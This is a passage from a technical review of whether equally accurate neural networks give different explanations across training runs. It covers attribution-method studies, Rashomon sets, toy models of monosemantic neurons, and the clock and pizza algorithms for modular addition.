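Apicella and colleagues varied three sources of randomness separately on five datasets. Three are tables of numbers describing spoken letter names (617 features), handwritten digits (64 features) and waveforms (21 features). The other two contain small pictures, of clothes in Fashion-MNIST and of everyday objects and animals in CIFAR-10. They used networks with two hidden layers for the tables and ResNet-20s, a standard type of image classifier, for the pictures.

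For each dataset, they trained pools of 100 networks. One pool differed only in the initial weights, another only in the order of the training data, another only in the dropout pattern, and the last in all three. They repeated this with four batch sizes (the number of examples a network processes between two updates of its weights), for a total of 8,000 networks. Average accuracy was nearly the same whichever source of chance varied, as the percentages for the smallest batch size show:

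| Dataset | Initial weights | Data order | Dropout | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken letters | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 86.4 ± 1.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 95.4 ± 0.6 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 95.4 ± 0.6 |
| Waveforms | 84.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 84.3 ± 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | 86.7 ± 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.0 ± 0.2 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 93.1 ± 0.2 |

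The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across the 100 networks in a pool.

A network belonged to the Rashomon set if its accuracy came within a chosen tolerance of the best in its pool, with tolerances ranging from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Apicella and colleagues compared pairs of these networks on inputs for which both made the same prediction. They used four attribution methods: gradients, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes credit back from the output one layer at a time) and occlusion (which covers part of the input and records how much the output changes).

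On the tabular data, top-k overlap was generally lowest between networks with different initial weights. It was higher between networks that differed only in data order or dropout, and also low when initial weights, data order and dropout all varied. The pattern was similar for all four attribution methods and for values of $k$ from 5% to 25% of the features, though conditions with close results occasionally swapped order. Gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, so the differences can't come merely from different internal arrangements of the same function.

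The sources of chance differed less on the image data. The reason is unclear from this experiment, because the image networks differed in architecture as well as data. Apicella and colleagues suggest that image networks may learn similar low-level visual features in every run. They also suggest that accidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values, than on a table where it contains only a handful. But two random rankings share 10% of their top 10% on average, however many features there are. Having more features only makes the overlap vary less.

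The number of networks in a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much their explanations vary. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights produced the widest spread of accuracy, so fewer networks came close to the best. These smaller sets nevertheless had the lowest overlap between explanations and often the highest ambiguity, which is the share of test examples on which at least two networks in the set give different answers. Adding a network to a set cannot lower its ambiguity, so size alone would have tended to make the smaller sets less ambiguous. On the image data, a wider tolerance admitted many more networks but hardly changed the overlap.

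The importance of the initial weights is compatible with separate valleys, with each starting point leading to a different one, but flat directions in a convex loss would also explain it. In the linear model with two identical features, the loss is convex, yet the starting weights still determine the explanation and the order of the data has no effect.

### Telling networks apart by their explanations

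An earlier study used a different measure and found what looks like almost total disagreement. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested whether a simple classifier could tell two networks apart from their explanations alone. They explained the same images for networks $a$ and $b$, and then trained a logistic regression to guess which network each explanation came from. Its accuracy, $M_{(a,b)}$, is 1 if it always guesses correctly and 0.5 if it does no better than a coin toss. The consistency score averages over all $\alpha$ pairs of networks:

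$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\left|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\right|$$

$C$ is 0 when the classifier can always tell the networks apart and 1 when it can only guess. If it is right 97.5% of the time for every pair, $C$ is 0.05.

They trained several types of network to recognise handwritten digits. They also took DenseNet-121, a large image network already trained on other pictures, and trained it further to detect edema (excess fluid) in 77,483 chest X-rays, 47.2% of which showed the condition. For comparison, they trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose training problem is convex. The last column below gives the average accuracy of the classifier that separates the explanations, calculated from the consistency score $C$ as $1 - C/2$.

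| Model and task | Explanation method | Consistency | Accuracy in telling two models apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits | SHAP | 0.94 | 53% |
| Network with two hidden layers, digits | SHAP | 0.07 | 97% |
| ResNet18, digits | SHAP | 0 | 100% |
| Two-layer convolutional network, digits | SHAP | 0.07 | 97% |
| Two-layer convolutional network, digits | Integrated Gradients | 0 | 100% |
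| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 83% |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 92% |

Two networks can have a consistency score of 0 even when their explanations are almost the same. Suppose the explanations differ only in one background pixel, which always has an importance of 0 in network A's explanations and 0.01 in network B's. A classifier can separate them perfectly using this pixel, so their consistency is 0, although their most important features are the same on every image.

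The score can also miss disagreement, because the classifier receives each explanation without the image it belongs to. Suppose network A attributes its answer to the left half of image 1 and the right half of image 2, while network B does the reverse. Each network has produced one "left" and one "right" explanation, so the classifier can't distinguish the two sets and the consistency score is 1, even though the networks disagree about both images. The support vector machines' score of 0.94 is good evidence that their explanations did not differ systematically, but only indirect evidence that they agreed about each digit.

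Watson and colleagues offer some evidence that the differences on X-rays were not trivial. When they mapped the differences between two networks' SHAP values onto the images, some fell on the lungs and heart, where a doctor would look, and others on the background. They take the background differences as a sign that each network may have learned its own accidental correlations. But they illustrate this with only three images, and the X-ray score for SHAP averages only six comparisons.

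Unlike Apicella and colleagues, they found similar consistency whichever source of randomness they varied. For the digit network with two hidden layers, the scores were 0.062 for data order, 0.066 for the random seed and 0.069 for dropout. The measure may be too sensitive to rank these conditions. Once a classifier can tell nearly all the explanations apart, further differences between them can hardly lower the score.

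### Text classifiers

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) found similar variation in text classifiers. They trained networks with ten different seeds on tasks such as judging film reviews and identifying diabetes from medical notes. They then explained the results with gradients, LIME and attention weights (which indicate how strongly a network draws on each word when it combines the words of a text). They report that, on average, 40–60% of the most important units differed between seeds. If this is a Jaccard distance, which they use for the top 20% of words, it corresponds to a top-k overlap between about 0.57 and 0.75.

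Their networks were not always equally accurate. For one architecture, accuracy on film reviews averaged 89.8% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the standard deviation on the diabetes notes was 2.3 points. Some of the variation in explanations could therefore come from differences in accuracy. Repeatedly averaging the weights during each training run made the explanations more similar across seeds. On the diabetes task, it also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy to about 0.3 points, though average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9%.

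Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, controlled for accuracy more carefully. They took CamemBERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of French text, and trained it further to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces, repeating this 200 times with different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, so they also selected smaller groups, including 100 networks between 95.0% and 95.7%, whose differences in accuracy were not statistically significant on their test set.

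They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the networks' predictions on two short news passages, and correlated the word scores from different networks. A correlation of 1 would mean identical explanations, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Networks compared | Correlation, passage 1 | Correlation, passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 0.13 | 0.38 |
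| 50 closest in accuracy | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 50 most accurate | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Restricting the comparison to networks of nearly equal accuracy made little difference, so unequal accuracy can't explain the disagreement. The correlations are also low for networks that all started from the same CamemBERT weights. The seed determined only the initial weights of a small added output module, the order of the articles and the dropout pattern.

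A reader could see the disagreement too. For one article that every network classified correctly, the explanations from two seeds emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while the explanation from a third emphasised nouns for political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". Bogaert and colleagues compared the networks with a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the share of adjectives or question marks. Its explanation was the same every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%. The correlations are a poor guide to the typical level of agreement because they come from only two passages, which differed considerably from each other.

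### Lending, driving and a simulated taxi

Unstable explanations matter in finance because a bank may have to justify its decisions. In a Bank of England staff working paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (2023), Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues trained networks to predict credit card defaults and stock returns. The networks made similar predictions but had different explanations, even when they differed only in arbitrary factors such as the seed. Simpler models with readable internals had similar accuracy and stable explanations. Kumar and colleagues point out that a bank could exploit the instability by choosing whichever explanation is most likely to pass an internal review.

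Kumar and colleagues use an explanation method that combines SHAP with DeepLift. DeepLift can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so some of the differences between explanations could come from the networks' internal arrangement alone. They acknowledge that the instability could come from the explanation method as well as the networks, and leave the question to future research.

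Spieker and colleagues trained tree-based models and neural networks to predict a car's actions, and found significant disagreement among the SHAP rankings of the tree-based models as well as among the explanations of the neural networks. The tree-based models varied because training used random subsets of the data and features. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity belongs to the problem itself, not just to how it is modeled. They also describe an earlier experiment by Müller and colleagues (2023), who trained networks from different starting points to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset and still found significant disagreement in their explanations.

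In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) tested more rigorously whether networks behaved identically. They trained 100 networks on the same examples of optimal driving to control a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A verification program then worked out every situation each network could reach and the action it would take there, so the comparison didn't depend on a sample of journeys. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

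The gradient-based importance rankings nevertheless varied among these 82 networks. The 21 rankings that the paper lists differ only modestly. The same five of the ten features come top in all of them: whether the task is finished, the fuel level, the taxi's two coordinates and whether a passenger is on board. The top-5 overlap is therefore 1 for every pair, and only the order within the top five varies. For instance, fuel comes second in some rankings and third in others.

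Gross and colleagues then tested five of the networks on longer tasks. The probability of completing seven jobs was 0 for two of them, 0.18 for a third, 0.94 for a fourth and 1 for the fifth. The networks had therefore learned different functions, even though they behaved identically on the original task. Some of these differences could have affected the rankings on the original task too, because Gross and colleagues averaged the importance scores over all possible situations, including ones that the taxi never reaches. They don't show that a network's ranking predicts whether it will fail on a longer task.

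### Is the explanation method unstable?

The instability could come from the explanation method rather than the networks. LIME, for instance, explains an image by hiding random groups of neighbouring pixels and observing how the output changes. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's heatmaps for the same network often change when LIME is run with a different random seed. The heatmaps also depend on how many altered images LIME uses. A researcher who compares one LIME explanation from each of two networks could therefore mistake LIME's own noise for a difference between the networks.

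The objection doesn't apply to every method. Gradients, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation don't use random sampling, so they return the same scores every time for the same network, input and settings. Apicella and colleagues used only these four methods. Random noise is also an unlikely cause of the low consistency scores in Watson and colleagues' study. If the noise affects both networks' explanations in the same way, it makes them harder to tell apart, which raises the consistency score.

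When an explanation method uses random sampling, researchers have to vary its seed separately from the network's training seed. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, did this with networks that predict from students' online activity whether they will pass a course. For each of four large online courses, Swamy trained five networks that differed only in their seed and explained their predictions for 100 students. Average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to students who pass and students who fail, was between 93% and 98%. Swamy then explained the best network for each course five times, using different seeds for the explanation method.

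The main explanation method was counterfactual, meaning it looked for the smallest change to a student's activity that would alter the prediction. The importance scores varied widely when the network's seed changed, but much less when the explanation method's seed changed, and almost not at all in two of the four courses. In a signal processing course, time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0 in one network and 0.34 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

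For LIME and SHAP, both kinds of seed caused considerable variation. The objection therefore partly holds for these methods, and running them only once on each network can't separate the two causes. It would be better to explain each network several times and check whether explanations differ more between networks than within one.

Watson and colleagues measured the quality of their explanations. Their measures included infidelity, which compares the change in output that an explanation predicts with the change that actually occurs when the input changes. They also measured sensitivity, or how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Across their experiments, consistency correlated only weakly with infidelity (0.4) and sensitivity (−0.3). They conclude that the explanations were faithful and that the inconsistency must come from the trained models.

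That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The weak correlation suggests that poor explanations were not the main reason for low consistency, but it doesn't show that the explanations were good, and the comparison covers only a few model types. The support vector machines' high score is more persuasive, because the same SHAP procedure gave them explanations that a classifier could barely tell apart. SHAP therefore doesn't produce separable explanations for every model.

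### Differences that exaggerate a model's behaviour

Even an explanation method with no random noise could exaggerate small differences between models. If one model relies slightly more on income than on age, and another does the reverse, their explanations name different top features although the models behave almost identically. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tested whether a disagreement between explanations corresponds to a difference in behaviour.

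In one study, researchers trained 85 models of six kinds on each of two datasets, covering California house prices and red wine quality. They kept the models whose average squared error was within 15% of the lowest. Whenever SHAP ranked different features highest for two models, the researchers changed those features in the input and checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature.

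| | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the Rashomon set | 16 | 27 |
| Comparisons in which SHAP named different top features | 10% | 12% |
| Of these, comparisons that failed the sensitivity test | 76% | 66% |

A comparison passes only if the result is right for both models. If each result were a coin toss, 75% of the comparisons would fail, so the observed rates are close to chance. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations of equally good models are often artefacts of the explanation method. The top feature in LIME's explanations differed between models in only 3% of comparisons on house prices and in fewer than 1% on wine. The models may rely on the same feature, or LIME may fail to show their differences.

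These results support the critic, but they may overstate the problem. The paper's main statement of the rule requires each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. Accurate explanations can fail this requirement. For the functions $2x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_1 + 4x_2$, a correct explanation names $x_1$ for the first and $x_2$ for the second, but the second function is also more sensitive to $x_1$ than the first is. The paper's definition of the score can instead be read as comparing the two features within each model, which would avoid this failure.

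The results may also not carry over to neural networks, because none of those among the 85 candidates was accurate enough to qualify. All the models compared were combinations of decision trees, whose outputs change in steps, so their response to a change in a feature may depend heavily on the size of the change. Spieker and colleagues chose that size from preliminary experiments and tested only 50 inputs for each dataset. Similar tests on neural networks could show how many of the differences that Apicella and colleagues found noticeably affect behaviour.

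### More training data

Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues in which explanations within a Rashomon set tended to become more stable as the training set grew.

Underspecification would explain why explanations agree more across seeds when there is more training data. A linear model with ten weights and six independent training examples has infinitely many perfect solutions, because there are six equations for ten unknowns. Each further independent example narrows the set of solutions, and ten determine the weights completely. But if two features are equal in every example, more data will not determine how the model should divide its reliance between them. Non-convexity alone gives no obvious reason to expect more agreement with more data, although additional examples also change the loss landscape.

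### From different explanations to easier ones

Nearly all these experiments measure whether explanations agree, not how easy the networks are to explain. Top-k overlap can be 0 for two networks that are equally easy to explain, and it can be 1 even if the explanations describe both networks poorly.

The metamorphic tests also score how faithful each model's explanations are. Spieker and colleagues changed each feature in turn and compared the effects on the model's output with the SHAP scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that SHAP ranked the features in exactly the right order of influence. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 among the 16 models of house prices and from 0.20 to 0.35 among the 27 models of wine quality. By this measure, SHAP explanations were more faithful for some models than for others in the same Rashomon set. However, the differences within each set were smaller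 than the difference between the two datasets. The models were again combinations of trees, and they differed in type and settings, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

Swamy's study gives limited evidence that neural networks differ in how simple their explanations are. In the signal-processing course, one of the five networks had importance scores that were mostly either 0 or at least 0.32, which gives a short list of relevant features. Another network's scores were spread more evenly. Swamy also tried adversarial training, in which networks learn from examples altered to mislead them. In the same course, the counterfactual method found 5% of the features important after adversarial training and 18% after ordinary training, at about the same accuracy. Adversarial training also made counterfactual explanations more consistent in some courses, but it generally did not do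 the same for LIME or SHAP.

Many of the existing experiments could provide a more direct test without further training. For example, one could fit a decision tree to each of the 100 networks in one of Apicella and colleagues' pools and record how large the tree has to be to match 95% of the network's answers. If the trees for equally accurate networks varied greatly in size, the seed would affect how easy a network is to explain as well as which features appear in its explanation.

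## Small networks whose features are known in advance

To measure how easy a network is to explain, a researcher needs to know what a correct explanation would look like. Researchers who use synthetic data know which features a network should respond to because they generated those features, whereas nobody knows this for certain with real X-rays or news articles. They can then check whether each neuron responds to one feature or to many, or whether an explanation highlights the part of an image where they put the object. These experiments can therefore test whether some equally accurate networks are easier to explain than others, and not just whether their explanations differ.

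### One neuron for each feature

Jermyn and colleagues generated examples from 512 features. Each feature appeared with probability 1/64, at a random strength between 0 and 1, so examples contained eight features on average. A fixed random matrix mixed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the original strengths from those numbers. The loss was the squared distance between the network's estimates and the true strengths.

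Each feature adds its own pattern to the 64 numbers. Two random patterns of this length typically overlap by about one eighth, so a feature at full strength makes many absent features look faintly present. This effect is called interference, and the network works despite it only because few features are present at once.

The network had a layer of 1,024 neurons between its input and its output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, adds a constant called its bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. To find out what a neuron responds to, Jermyn and colleagues gave the network inputs that contained a single feature at full strength. If $h_{ij}$ is the response of neuron $i$ to feature $j$ alone, which is never negative, the neuron's monosemanticity is

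$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_{ij}}{\sum_j h_{ij} + 10^{-10}}.$$

This is the neuron's strongest response as a share of all its responses. The tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero when a neuron never responds. With four features instead of 512, the measure works like this:

| Responses to the four features | Sum | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
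| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if its score exceeded 0.999, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

They then trained networks with different learning rates, which set the size of each step in gradient descent. The networks reached the same loss, or a very slightly lower one at high learning rates, but the number of monosemantic neurons varied greatly. Low learning rates produced networks with many polysemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. The other four features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

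A shortage of training data can't explain the difference, because the networks received newly generated examples at every step. But the experiment varied a training setting rather than the random seed, so it doesn't show how much the outcome depends on chance.

The monosemantic networks were also easier to explain. Jermyn and colleagues worked out how these networks recover a feature. The neuron assigned to it stays at zero until the feature appears to have a strength of about 0.4, because weaker signals are probably interference. Above that point, the network's estimate of the feature's strength rises towards the true value. If a feature has two neurons, the estimate can change slope twice and follow strong signals more closely. About 65 polysemantic neurons remain, and together they raise every estimate slightly in proportion to the input. When features were rarer, and interference therefore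 less common, the neurons began to respond at about 0.3 instead of 0.4, which fits this explanation.

In the most polysemantic networks, a typical neuron responds to most of the 512 features. Jermyn and colleagues tried several methods of analysis but could not work out how these networks compute their outputs. Someone else might succeed, but the team, using the same tools, could explain one network but not another that had the same architecture, task and loss.

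### Steering training with the biases

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron at zero unless its weighted sum is large, which filters out interference. This suggested that starting every neuron with a bias of about −1 could lead training to a monosemantic solution rather than a polysemantic one.

With such a low bias, no neuron responds at first, so the gradients are zero and training can't begin. Jermyn and colleagues therefore applied a small weight decay to the biases, which gradually moves them towards zero until the neurons start to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the finished networks would be minima of the original loss. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was comparable to that of ordinarily trained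 ones.

Penalizing the neurons' activity gave about the same result by changing the loss landscape to favour solutions in which fewer neurons respond. Starting from negative biases instead changes the path training takes through the landscape, and so which minimum it reaches. The success of starting from negative biases is therefore good evidence that the path of training can determine how readable a network is.

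The losses were not always equal, though. Jermyn and colleagues compared negative with ordinary starting biases in networks of different widths. The losses were indistinguishable with 16 to 128 neurons, but the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better with more neurons than features. When features were so dense that an average example contained about 128 of them, twice as many as there were input numbers, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

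In another task, each example was a mixture of the differences between two sets of feature strengths, and the network had to recover the absolute value of each difference. The more monosemantic networks had lower loss on this task, so the readable and unreadable solutions were not equally good. Negative starting biases weren't enough by themselves, and several networks stayed largely polysemantic. The method also needed a high learning rate or a slower weight decay. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the task takes longer to learn, so the biases rise too far before the network finds the monosemantic solution.

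They also "weakly" believe that the monosemantic and polysemantic solutions lie in separate basins. If a path of equal loss connected them, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off. This evidence is indirect, since they did not search for a path. In some of their runs the number did keep rising after that point, especially when some features were much rarer than others. They suggest that the network was still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the loss. If they are right, the number of monosemantic neurons over time is a poor test of whether the basins are connected. Later experiments test such connections directly.

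### An object in a field of noise

Schaffer and colleagues used synthetic images to test whether training produces the three kinds of token-decoding map that their theorem allows: aligned, inverted and unexplainable. Each 20-by-20-pixel image contained an 8-by-8-pixel object, placed at a random position in random noise. Because they had placed the object themselves, they knew which patches an aligned map should highlight.

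The networks were small 12-layer transformers trained on two tasks. Classifiers had to identify which of 10 or 20 classes the object belonged to. Contrastive networks had to match each image with a list of numbers that stood in for its caption, much as models such as CLIP learn to match real pictures with text. The classifiers were trained in 66 settings and the contrastive networks in 81, with three seeds per setting.

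The most influential setting was the ratio of object to background noise:

$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average variance of the object's pixel values}}{\text{average variance of the background's pixel values}}}$$

At a ratio of 2, the object's values are spread twice as widely as the background's. At 1 they are equally spread, and the object is hardest to separate from the noise. The typical outcomes were:

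| Ratio | Classifiers | Contrastive networks |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | aligned | inverted |
| Close to 1 | unexplainable | aligned |
| Well above 1 | inverted | inverted |

Between these values, the contrastive networks tended to be unexplainable. Schaffer and colleagues found the same trends with smaller contrastive networks and with a harder version of the classification task. They don't explain why the ratio has these effects.

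Comparing seeds within a setting shows that equally accurate solutions to one task differ. The table doesn't show this, because it compares networks trained on different data. In one contrastive setting, one seed gave an aligned network, another an inverted one and a third an unexplainable one. In a setting with a ratio close to 1, where contrastive networks are usually aligned, one of the three seeds gave an inverted network. Similar exceptions occurred among the classifiers.

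Differences in performance are an unlikely explanation. Schaffer and colleagues left out 11 of the 243 contrastive networks because their training failed to converge. Among the rest, networks trained on the same task performed about equally well, judged by how often the right image was among the top five of 10,000 candidates for a caption. Almost all the classifiers came close to 100% accuracy where the aligned and inverted patterns were clearest. As in Jermyn and colleagues' experiment, every training step used new examples, about 61 million in total for each classifier.

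These results fill two gaps left by the theorem. Gradient descent reached all three regimes by itself, and the tokens decoded here do influence the loss. But each setting was run with only three seeds, so the experiments give little idea of how often each regime occurs.

How far the regimes differ in explainability is less clear. An inverted map separates the object from the background just as well as an aligned one, and anyone who knows that it is inverted can reverse it. But a user normally has only the map, and would take the background for the object. The label "unexplainable" depends only on the share of images with aligned maps, so a network with this label may have uninformative maps, or clear maps that are aligned for some classes and inverted for others. Schaffer and colleagues found that some of their classifiers treated different groups of classes in opposite ways.

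### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 12, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and because each pair of numbers has only one right answer, two perfect networks can differ only in how they compute it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on modular addition with a limit of 59 and found two procedures for computing the answer.

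Both procedures first place the numbers at equal intervals around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

The **clock** procedure adds the angles. The sum of 240° and 180° is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

The **pizza** procedure finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which is inside the circle. For 8 and 6, this point is at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle also gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. The procedure is called pizza because the possible answers divide the disc into slices.

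The two procedures give different logits. With $p$ numbers and $w = 2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$ sets the spacing on the circle, the logits for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It falls to zero if the two numbers are opposite each other:

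| Sum, with a limit of 12 | Clock logit of the right answer | Pizza logit of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network that uses only one circle can't tell these pairs apart. Zhong and colleagues found that their network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When they left it only one circle, it was right 32.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

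With a circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's logits, and the clock formula for about 75%. Another network behaved more like a clock, and its accuracy didn't depend on the distance between the two numbers.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the network computes mainly with attention or with ReLUs. The clock procedure adds angles, which requires multiplying numbers, and a transformer's attention step can do that. The pizza procedure only needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. They varied the strength of attention from 0, where every token receives equal weight, to 1, where attention works normally. Networks tended to learn the clock when attention was strong and the pizza when it was weak, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn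 the clock. All the runs they compared had 100% validation accuracy.

This is clear evidence of explanation multiplicity, but weaker evidence for the other two claims. The clock and pizza algorithms can each be written in one line of mathematics, so neither is much harder to explain than the other. Changing the width or the attention strength also changes the network and therefore its loss landscape, so two networks with different attention strengths are not two minima of the same loss.

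The runs that fit neither description may be more relevant to explainability. Among transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34.31% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. These figures may make unfamiliar procedures look more common than they are, because the test for circles was strict (a score of at least 99.5%).

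### One procedure or several?

Later studies dispute that clock and pizza are separate procedures. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. With the exact theorem, one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14.

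A limit such as 59 has no smaller factors, so this doesn't work directly. McCracken and colleagues show that a neuron can narrow the answer down approximately. It responds when the answer is in a certain stretch of a circle, and other neurons do the same on circles with different spacings. Each stretch contains many wrong answers, but only the right answer fits the responses on all the circles. They calculate that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the limit, and their trained networks followed this pattern.

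They tested the account on transformers of both kinds and on plain networks without attention, with one to four layers. In most cases they could replace the first-layer neurons with simple waves, and later neurons with sums of waves, without reducing accuracy. But they claim the networks are alike only at an abstract level. They compare them to two programmers' implementations of the same search algorithm with different data structures, and accept that the compiled code can differ significantly. One explanation of the general strategy can therefore cover all these networks, but tracing the computation step by step may still require several.

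Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally. They grouped the hidden neurons by circle and examined each group's inputs together. Across hundreds of networks, those with normal attention and those with constant attention had almost the same pattern, the pizza's disc of halfway points. They found the disc even in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. A plain network that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, had a doughnut-shaped pattern. The disc is a flattened doughnut, so they count both as one family.

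The two groups disagree partly because they judged networks by different measurements. Zhong and colleagues used outputs and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the signals that enter the hidden neurons. Two explanations of the same network can therefore differ because they describe different stages or use different levels of detail. Researchers who want to count the "different algorithms" among equally accurate networks have to choose a stage and a level of detail first.

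There is more agreement that the computation uses waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that this pattern emerged in all training runs from random initial weights, and describes a network of 512 neurons in which each neuron settled on a single frequency, meaning one spacing of the circle. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

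Even networks with the same procedure can differ in how many neurons carry it out. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, estimated this number from the strength $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

$$\text{effective number of neurons} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Four neurons with equal strengths have an effective number of four, while strengths of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 16/10, or 1.6. In a layer of 256 neurons, ordinary training with Adam, a common version of gradient descent, gave an effective number of about 154. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be equally large for every neuron in the layer, the number rose to about 254, and accuracy on unseen sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

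The accuracies are close but not equal. Applying the equalised gradients to a network that had already learned the task gives a better comparison, because this spread the computation over more neurons without changing test accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 95% throughout the change, which suggests that no high loss barrier separates the compact and spread-out solutions, although accuracy is only a rough guide to loss. The effective number varied little between seeds, so the training method mattered much more than chance here.

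An analyst has fewer neurons to trace in a smaller circuit. About 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused after ordinary training, so the analyst could largely ignore them. But the small and large circuits perform the same periodic computation, and a short mathematical description fits both. The smaller circuit is therefore easier to explain only if the explanation has to account for individual neurons.

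### From small networks to large ones

Researchers often hope to apply what they learn from small networks to large ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, note that doing so may depend on the universality hypothesis, the unproven idea that similar features and circuits recur across tasks and models. The dispute over clock and pizza shows that the hypothesis is hard to settle even for one arithmetic task.

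Some findings are more likely than others to carry over to real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied networks much like those of Jermyn and colleagues, expects monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to exist in real networks too, and both kinds do occur in real image classifiers. It describes its results on learning dynamics as much more uncertain. Jermyn and colleagues' main finding, that the learning rate and starting biases determine which solution training reaches, concerns learning dynamics, so it is also less certain to carry over.

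Their measure of monosemanticity is also hard to apply to a large model. It requires a complete list of features and, for each feature, an input that contains only that feature. Nobody has such a list for photographs or text. Their task required the network to produce the 512 features directly, so it was natural for a network with 1,024 neurons to give each feature its own neuron. A real task may reward combinations of features that have no simple description, and a large model may have to represent more features than it has neurons.

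Network size can change the results even within these experiments, and not always in the same direction. Jermyn and colleagues found more monosemantic neurons in wider networks, but Zhong and colleagues found that deeper transformers were less likely to arrange numbers in circles. When Sager and colleagues widened the layer from 256 to 2,048 neurons, the gap between their two training methods grew from about 100 effective neurons to about 1,700.

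## Internal features and circuits compared across training runs

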